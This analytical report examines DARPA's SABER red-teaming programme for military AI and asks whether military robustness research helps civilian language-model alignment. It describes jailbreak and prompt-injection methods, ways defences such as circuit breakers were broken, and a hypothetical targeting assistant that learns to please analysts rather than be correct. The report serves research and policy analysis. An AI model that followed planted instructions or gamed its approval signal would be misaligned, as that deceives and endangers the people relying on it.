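DARPA's solution is a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Contractors develop the team's methods, and government specialists use them against finished vehicles and drones that other research groups supply. The team can target the sensors, the training data and the surroundings as well as the model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model. In DARPA's *Sharpening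 AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he says that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine several kinds of attack.

The organisers will also vary how much the red team knows about the system, from full knowledge to almost none. This repeats RAND's experiment on attacker knowledge, but with real machines. On RAND's small image classifier, secrecy prevented little of the damage. If secrecy protects a real drone much better, armies will have a stronger reason to invest in it.

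### Exercises and scoring

DARPA planned SABER as a 24-month programme. After four months of preparation, the red team has nine months to try to slow down autonomous ground vehicles, then nine months to try to make the reconnaissance or strike missions of small helicopter-type drones fail. Each nine-month exercise includes four week-long experiments, the first of which uses existing methods to set a baseline. The programme's last two months are for writing up the methods and lessons.

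DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where P is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle or drone keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three θs are weights that add up to one, and DARPA can change them between exercises. A higher R means a more effective red team. The targets are improvements over the baseline of 10% by the third month of each exercise, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth.

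Suppose the weights are equal and the first attack leaves a vehicle with 90% of its speed, with time and cost each at 0.6. The average of the three numbers is 0.7, so R is about 1.43. If the team then halves the time and cost without slowing the vehicle further, the average falls to 0.5 and R improves by 40% to 2.0, enough to meet the final target.

Rewarding speed and low cost makes sense, since an enemy is more likely to use a cheap attack than an expensive one. But a rising score does not necessarily mean that attacks do more damage. A commander would need to see P separately to judge how robust a vehicle is.

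No results from the exercises appear to be public yet. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gave early November 2025 as the planned start, which would put the start of the drone exercise in December 2026. The work probably started later. BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract became public only in February 2026, in Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for work that includes field tests and physical attacks.

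### Testing instead of defence

SABER does not develop defences, despite the word "securing" in its name. Its FAQ states that the programme "is not interested in defense" and that making the tested systems more robust is out of scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' developers. The FAQ also ranks provable guarantees below operational effectiveness, whereas GARD had put theory and defence first.

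The change is understandable. DARPA chose systems that armed forces could field within one to three years, and a commander deciding whether to use a drone next year cannot wait for a general theory. Many earlier defences failed, so it is also reasonable to measure the danger before paying for new ones. If the exercises show that attacks rarely work outdoors, the Pentagon could spend the money on better protection against jamming instead.

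But passing tests provides limited assurance. A drone that completed all 30 of its missions under attack could still have a true failure rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence, even if the missions were independent and typical of real ones. A real enemy may also try something the red team did not. Failures are more informative, because a single successful attack proves a weakness exists. SABER is therefore better suited to finding weaknesses than to certifying that a weapon has none.

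The focus on nearly ready systems also affects which weaknesses the programme can find. DARPA told bidders to assume that the machines operate independently, though it might experiment with swarms. The programme might therefore not test an attack that spreads false messages through a group of drones.

### Who gets to know the results

Anyone can download GARD's tools, but SABER's findings will be much harder to obtain. Participants in SABER's exercises need at least a Secret security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance.

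Armed forces benefit from keeping a weakness secret until they repair it. If a report revealed that a certain drone cannot recognise a certain pattern, enemies could use the pattern to hide from it. The methods could also be useful for attack. US Cyber Command is one of the intended users of SABER's results, and DARPA confirms that ways to attack an enemy's AI-enabled drones are within the programme's scope. An army that hopes to use a method against an enemy has a reason to keep it secret even after repairing its own drones.

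Classification prevents outsiders from checking the conclusions. If the Pentagon announced that its drones had passed a red-team test, nobody without a clearance could tell how hard the red team had tried, how many trials it had run or how much it had known about the drones. DARPA could reduce this problem by publishing overall success rates and the number of trials without identifying the weapons or the methods.

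Secret findings may also matter in law. Under Kwik's approach, a deployer is responsible for countermeasures that it could foresee and identify. If a classified test had shown that a drone mistakes a certain object for a weapon, the deployer could hardly call a later accident unforeseeable, though the victims would probably never learn about the test.

### Language models get different treatment

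SABER excludes language models. Its call for proposals limits the programme to discriminative AI (models that interpret data, such as detectors) because armed forces will use such models widely in the near future. Bastian also told SIGNAL Media that companies already red-team language models but pay little attention to the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

That is a good reason to spend scarce money on detectors, but companies' own tests may not cover military uses. A model that resists prompt injections in web pages might still follow one in a captured logistics report, especially if its developers never had access to such reports.

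Other rules partly fill this gap. The US defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires a standard framework for assessing AI models the Pentagon already uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to the legal research group LawAI. The White House memorandum's order for standard testing methods covers national security AI generally, so it should apply to language models too. The memorandum also requires agencies to make the most advanced commercial models available to their staff "without delay". It set the same 120-day deadline for speeding up purchases and drafting the testing methods, so staff could receive new models before the methods are ready.

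The White House also wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a model or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation. It could also delay security fixes, because an update that makes a model more resistant to prompt injection may count as a material change.

SABER's contracts with BAE Systems and Kitware total $7.9 million, about 1% of the $800 million maximum value of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies. SABER probably has other contractors, and the AI companies may receive less than the maximum, so the true ratio could be quite different. But DARPA warned bidders that SABER had a "limited budget".

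### Allies and China

America's allies have made similar but more general commitments. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to testing the safety, security and robustness of military AI throughout its life, and the 2024 revision calls for a testing network across the alliance. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to withstand adversarial examples but exempts systems made exclusively for military use, so European governments decide for themselves how robust their weapons must be.

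The clearest public evidence about China is academic. Researchers in Xi'an tested both the aircraft patches and the wrapped Peugeot, so Chinese institutions study these attacks and publish some of their findings. Their papers do not show what the Chinese armed forces require of their own weapons, or whether those forces run exercises like SABER's.

### Academic papers or battlefield losses?

Armed forces might pay for robustness research because they have lost weapons to countermeasures in battle, or because academic papers alarmed them. The dates help to tell these explanations apart.

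| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | First version of Directive 3000.09 |
| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples |
| 2017 | MIT researchers print the turtle |
| 2019 | DARPA announces GARD |
| February 2022 | Russia launches its full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| January 2023 | The revised directive requires robust AI |
| August 2023 | Satellite pictures show tyres on Russian bombers |
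| March 2025 | DARPA announces SABER |
| May 2026 | Photographs of zebra-striped trucks circulate |

DARPA announced GARD three years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so losses there cannot explain it. Its stated purpose was to deal with the attacks in academic papers. The revised directive also came before the tyres and the stripes.

The war had more influence on SABER, though apparently not through losses. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a slide presentation for bidders, cites a 2017 paper on physical attacks and news reports about AI-enabled drones and gun turrets in Ukraine. The call for proposals also mentions recent conflicts to show how useful such weapons are. Research papers had thus revealed the weakness, and the war made it urgent by showing that armies would soon depend on these systems. If adversarial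 attacks had already defeated many American weapons, DARPA would have had little reason to describe them as undemonstrated, unless the losses were secret.

Neither explanation accounts for the first version of the directive, which listed enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of weapon failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. Armed forces already expected enemies to interfere with autonomous weapons a year before Szegedy and colleagues first showed that changes too small to see could make a classifier label a school bus an ostrich.

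## Whether military robustness work helps civilian AI alignment

Armed forces pay researchers to make AI harder to deceive, and this work may also make civilian AI safer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within limits they set. An email assistant fails at this if it obeys an instruction hidden in a web page and sends its user's messages to a stranger. Preventing this is similar to keeping a painted pattern from fooling a drone.

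Carry-over is the usefulness of military robustness work for civilian alignment. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Military and civilian developers both face inputs that somebody has chosen to make a learned model fail.
2. Military money produces knowledge about this problem.
3. Researchers publish the knowledge.
4. The knowledge applies to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots.
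5. Resisting manipulation is part of being aligned.

Even if all five are true, the military money matters only if nobody else would have paid for the same work as soon.

### Attacks on chatbots and on weapons

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a malicious user, who tries to jailbreak a chatbot, from a malicious third party, who plants a prompt injection in material the model processes for an honest user. A soldier who paints a truck to fool a drone resembles the third party, because both are outsiders who control part of the model's input. Malicious users have no close counterpart in war, since drone operators rarely try to trick their own drones. Research on deceiving weapons is therefore more relevant to prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

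Most civilian companies may not need robust models at all, as Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and it usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors cost the same and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, robustness is worthwhile only when

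z < A × p

even before counting the cost of training. With a 95% accurate model and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. An army whose enemy disguised 30% of its vehicles could accept a drop to 66.5%.

Attacks often cost more than ordinary errors, however. If a successful attack costs k times as much, the same equation gives

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

Suppose only one input in 10,000 is an attack, but a successful attack does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors. A company could then give up as much as 8.6 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. As an extreme case, Carlini and colleagues mention that some alignment researchers believe a sufficiently advanced model could threaten humanity's survival. If those researchers are right, a single successful attack could be devastating.

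Raff and colleagues prefer remedies outside the model, such as requiring users to register or checking random samples of its output. They make an exception for software that an attacker can take apart in private, such as an antivirus program. An attacker can do the same with a captured drone or a language model whose parameters anyone can download.

### Who paid for research on jailbreaks

Funding acknowledgements are the most direct public evidence that military money has produced knowledge about language models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and two colleagues, presents the best-known jailbreak generated by a program. The program searches for a string of text that makes a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Jain,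 Schwarzschild and colleagues, tests defences against this attack. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024) describes a quicker attack, and *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) is about language models that classify text.

Other researchers built shared tests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) covers jailbreaks, and *AgentDojo* (2024) tests how well assistants that use software tools withstand prompt injection. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity, and *SoK* (2026) surveys robustness against jailbreaks. *WARD* (2026) and *SecPO* (2026) propose defences against prompt injection.

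| Paper | Funding printed in the paper |
|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation (NSF); computing from the Center for AI Safety |
| Jain and colleagues | None printed |
| *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* | DARPA's GARD programme, for one researcher |
| *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* | GARD and another DARPA programme, the Navy, the Army, NSF, Amazon, Capital One |
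| Chao and colleagues | None for the benchmark itself; individual researchers had support from the Army Research Office, the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, NSF and others |
| *AgentDojo* | armasuisse for one researcher, the Swiss National Science Foundation for another |
| *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* | Army Research Office, NSF |
| *SoK* | China's National Natural Science Foundation, two Shanghai public funders |
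| *WARD* | Singapore's National Research Foundation and Ministry of Education |
| *SecPO* | Noyce Foundation, Google, NVIDIA, Tinker, Open Philanthropy |

Six of the ten papers list some military support, but they are not a random sample, so that proportion is weak evidence about the whole field. Albert and colleagues found military funding behind about a third of the papers they examined, and their count is a better guide to the years before chatbots.

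An acknowledgement also doesn't show how the money was spent. It may have paid a student's salary or supported a broader project in which the paper played a small part. Only two of the ten papers name GARD. Zou and colleagues thank DARPA without naming a programme, so their paper is not evidence that GARD led to the best-known jailbreak. The acknowledgements do show that military funders supported several of the people who did important work on language models.

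### Who uses GARD's tools now

GARD's most popular tool started as a civilian project. IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) before GARD began and moved it to the Linux Foundation in July 2020. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said the programme "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. According to the notice in IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the material is only partially based on work that DARPA supported.

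ART now contains 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules, and works with images, tables, sound and video. VentureBeat reported that IBM had also made it available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 6,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred it, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Stars work like bookmarks, so the count indicates interest rather than use.

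Armory, the test bed that GARD did create, has attracted much less interest. Ecosyste.ms lists 183 stars for the original version, which is now only for GARD's own researchers. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*, funded by DARPA and the US Army, is meant to replace it for everyone else. The replacement had 18 stars in July 2025.

The Pentagon is the clearest current user. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes a selection of ART's functions for people who test military AI. HEART belongs to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a Pentagon programme whose Army contract also helped to pay for Armory-library. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* gives drones and surveillance as example uses of HEART. ART, a company's public library, has thus gained military funding and then a military edition. Civilians can still use the improved library, but the best-documented benefit has gone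 to armed forces.

Some civilian institutions have built their own tools for testing models against attacks. The US standards agency NIST created Dioptra, a platform for testing many combinations of attack and defence, because researchers usually evaluate a defence under only a narrow range of conditions. GARD's organisers had made much the same complaint.

### What armed forces publish

GARD was deliberately open. DARPA (2021) quotes Draper's comparison with cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that others can try to break them. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tools were for the private sector as well as the military and the rest of the government. The Pentagon also paid for *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) and approved it for unlimited public release. The paper treats AI red-teaming as a specialised form of the red-teaming long used in computer security.

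That approval is also a reason for doubt, because the Pentagon can refuse it and may do so for SABER's results. Such secrecy matters fairly little to language-model developers, who would learn almost nothing about chatbots from one drone's blind spot. It matters more to makers of self-driving cars and delivery drones, because their machines use similar cameras and detectors and the public literature lacks field tests by a capable red team.

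### From pictures to language

Some knowledge about images has helped researchers attack language models. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried existing text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot that its developers had trained to avoid harmful output. The attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time, compared with up to 84% on GPT-2, an older model without such training. But the attacks also failed to find successful inputs in test cases that the team had built to contain them, so the low success rate on Vicuna was evidence of weak attacks rather than a robust model.

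The team then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. Adjusting pixel values, the standard method, easily made the models produce abusive text. The team expected that better text attacks would eventually work too. Zou and colleagues published such an attack the following month, built mostly from small changes to existing techniques.

Defences have carried over less predictably. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, inspired *SmoothLLM* (2023). *SmoothLLM* randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt, because attack strings found by computation tend to stop working when a few characters change. In one setting, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models tested. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead varies the wording while trying to keep the meaning.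 For images, smoothing comes with a guarantee that covers pixel changes up to a set limit. The useful part of that guarantee did not carry over to language, because the limit has no natural equivalent when an attacker can write anything.

Adversarial training was harder to adapt to language models. An attack on an image classifier may need only one gradient calculation, so developers can attack every image during training. Jain and colleagues estimated that Zou's text attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack, so they trained a model on human-written harmful prompts instead. Computed attacks still succeeded 95–96% of the time, compared with 96% without this training. When the team also penalised harmful answers directly, the model repeated the same word in response to almost everything.

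That was not the final word on the method. *SecPO* applies adversarial training to prompt injection, although its acknowledgement lists no military funder.

A simple filter did much better than experience with images would have suggested. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

log PPL = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token in position i, and p is the probability the model gives that token after the preceding ones. Perplexity (PPL) is high for gibberish, and computed jailbreaks are usually gibberish, so the filter caught nearly all of them. When Jain and colleagues designed attacks to keep the perplexity low, at most about a third passed a stricter version that checked ten tokens at a time. Attackers had broken comparable filters for images. The stricter filter also stopped about 9% of ordinary requests, and it offers little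 protection against fluent text written by a person. Jain and colleagues warned that stronger attacks might change these results, and Nasr and colleagues later broke most of the language-model defences they tested.

Testing habits have carried over best. DARPA observed that developers often expect a defence to work against many attacks, then find that a minor variation defeats it. GARD's "test dummies", defences already known to be broken, let researchers practise finding such faults. This skill is also useful with language models. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) tested a promising defence called circuit breakers, and after a few simple changes his attacks succeeded every time. He describes overly optimistic testing as a recurring problem, from early work on images to recent work on language models. But his attack altered the numbers that represent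 words inside the model, which an outsider typing into a chat window can't do.

*SmoothLLM* also calls an adaptive attack the "gold standard" for testing. Its developers tried one and found it no stronger than an ordinary attack, but a team testing its own defence may miss weaknesses that a determined opponent would find. Most researchers now accept that such tests are necessary, and this acceptance is probably a more lasting benefit than any one defence.

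Work tied to a particular sensor or object helps language-model developers least. What RAND's retrained radar detector learned about bright reflectors on vehicles cannot help a chatbot reject a false instruction, and neither can what a detector learns from zebra-striped trucks. Much of the work an army most urgently needs is this specific, though it may still help civilian drones or cars.

### What would have happened without the military money

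Civilian funders would probably have paid for much of this research eventually. Companies have a commercial reason to stop their assistants from leaking customers' data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contributed researchers to the study by Nasr and colleagues. Singapore, China, technology companies and foundations have paid for recent papers, so the field no longer depends on any one army's budget.

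Military money may have mattered more before 2023, when few companies sold chatbots and robustness had less commercial value. It helped keep experienced researchers in the field, and they could switch quickly to language models when these became important. Kolter helped develop the smoothing guarantee for images in 2019 and the language-model jailbreak in 2023. He also served on the doctoral committee of Alexander Robey, who helped create JailbreakBench and whose thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes work on jailbreaks.

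These careers show how knowledge moved between subjects, but not that it would have moved more slowly without the Pentagon, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed otherwise. The money may also have taken time away from other work, since a researcher can't spend the same two years on printed patches and prompt injection. Most plausibly, military funding sped up some useful work, perhaps by months or a few years, rather than making it possible.

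Military projects also draw on civilian research. IBM's HEART documentation refers military testers to work by Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr on why attacks fail and how to test defences. *REBAR* (2026), a DARPA-funded proposal for an ethics benchmark for autonomous systems, cites civilian research on "robot constitutions", which are written rules for how a robot should behave. Citations are weak evidence of influence, but armed forces seem to gain at least as much from civilian robustness research as they contribute to it, and their gains are easier to document.

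### Why robustness is not alignment

Resisting manipulation is part of alignment, since an assistant that follows its user's wishes only until a stranger manipulates it with a clever prompt has a serious alignment problem. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, devotes a chapter to attacks on aligned models. But a system that resists all such manipulation can still pursue the wrong goal.

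Bounded robustness means only that no permitted change to an input can move the model's output away from the correct answer. The correct answer is easy to find for a photograph of a truck, but when the input is a request for advice, deciding what the model should answer is much of the alignment problem. A model trained towards the wrong answer can pass the robustness test perfectly, and it will then give that wrong answer to every permitted rewording of the request.

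Suppose an army trains an assistant to recommend targets and rewards it whenever an analyst approves its list. The assistant learns to produce lists that convince analysts, whether or not they are correct. It ignores every instruction planted in captured documents, so it passes all the tests for prompt injection. But it still recommends an empty factory over the real depot, because three neat reports about the factory are more persuasive than twelve confusing ones about the depot. Better protection against enemies would not fix this, because the assistant's training, not an enemy, gave it the wrong aim.

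The model that Jain and colleagues spoiled by training is an even simpler example. A chatbot that answers every request with "cannot" is immune to jailbreaks but useless to its users.

Attack methods can nevertheless help with alignment when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues use adversarial inputs mainly to measure a model's worst behaviour, much as engineers might test a self-driving car in situations that nobody would deliberately create. Such a search can uncover harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but only if the searcher has a way to recognise it. Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output contained a particular abusive word, which a computer can check. Bad target recommendations would be difficult to find this way because the assistant that writes convincing lists has learned to make them hard to recognise.

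### Resisting enemies and accepting correction

Hardening a system against interference could also make it harder to control. An army wants its drone to ignore a false order to turn back but obey a real one from its commander. The two orders may contain the same words and differ only in who sent them and whether that person has authority over the drone, so a model can't distinguish them by the words alone.

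Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, shows what civilian developers want. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is not evidence of how the company's models behave.

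Engineers can reduce the conflict by handling the stop command outside the learned model. Separate software can check the command's cryptographic signature and cut power to the weapon whatever the model outputs, so hardening the model does not affect the stop command.

Like human confirmation, this works only while the signal gets through. If drones stopped whenever they lost contact, an enemy could defeat a whole fleet by jamming, so armies have a reason to choose drones that keep operating without it. An AI office assistant can usually stop and wait, though this causes some delay, so civilian developers should not copy that design.

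A similar conflict arises over retraining. Jain and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its safeguards with further training, without a jailbreak. Developers would therefore like models that resist retraining by thieves. But a model that resists all retraining would also be hard for its developer to correct if it turned out to have learned the wrong goal. The developer could keep and correct an unhardened copy, although this would not fix copies already in use.

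### One detector in a weapon and a rescue robot

Suppose engineers harden a detector so that it finds people despite dust, unusual postures and patterned clothing. In these conditions, it now finds 90 people out of 100, up from 60. One buyer installs it in a robot that searches collapsed buildings, and another installs the same software in an armed robot.

With the more robust detector, the rescue robot finds 30 more of every 100 people trapped in such conditions, and the armed robot finds 30 more of every 100 soldiers hiding in them. Better detection protects civilians if the armed robot can tell them from soldiers and holds fire when it detects them, but it leads to more civilian deaths if the robot fires at anyone in a certain area. A false positive may make rescuers dig for a few minutes in the wrong place, whereas it may get someone near the armed robot killed, so the two buyers should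 require different levels of confidence before their robots act. These differences all lie outside the detector, and making it more robust does not improve either robot's goal.

The rescue team might not want all of the hardening. Hardly anyone tries to hide from a rescue robot, so p in the formula from Raff and colleagues is close to zero, and almost any loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the benefit. If training against patterned clothing makes the detector miss two more of every 100 people in ordinary clothes, the team is better off without it. Training for dust and unusual postures is valuable even when there is no enemy, so military research on natural robustness may do more for rescue robots than research on deliberate deception.

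### Do robust weapons kill fewer people by mistake?

The main ethical objection to military robustness research is that it makes weapons more usable, since a commander may leave behind a weapon that he or she expects to fail. The objection applies even when the research is used as intended, because making military AI effective is an open aim of the work. IBM's *DoD Tutorial* for HEART calls protection against adversarial attacks a matter of national security and promises "safer and more effective defense operations". Publishing the methods also helps hostile armies.

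The usual reply is that robustness also prevents mistaken killings. In Kwik's story of the turtle figurines, a more robust sentry gun would have spared the villagers. Draper made a similar case when he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the goal was to develop tools "so that all systems are safe".

Both points can be true of the same weapon. Suppose an army uses a weapon in 100 attacks a month and 4% of them, or four attacks, hit the wrong people. Hardening halves the error rate to 2%, but the army, now more confident, uses the weapon 300 times, and mistaken attacks rise to six. If the 200 additional attacks replaced artillery strikes that went wrong 5% of the time, however, they would cause four mistaken attacks in place of ten, and civilians would be better off overall. The net effect depends on how much more the army fights and which weapons it would otherwise have used. No published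 study of AI weapons seems to have measured either.

The reply is also stronger for some kinds of robustness research than others. Training a detector to ignore patterns that make it mistake ornaments for rifles directly protects civilians, whereas training it to find soldiers who wear adversarial patterns mainly makes the weapon deadlier. The second kind of training also removes any protection the patterns gave civilians who wore them. A funder who wanted robustness research mainly to save civilians would therefore prioritize reducing false positives, as the Pentagon's directive does.
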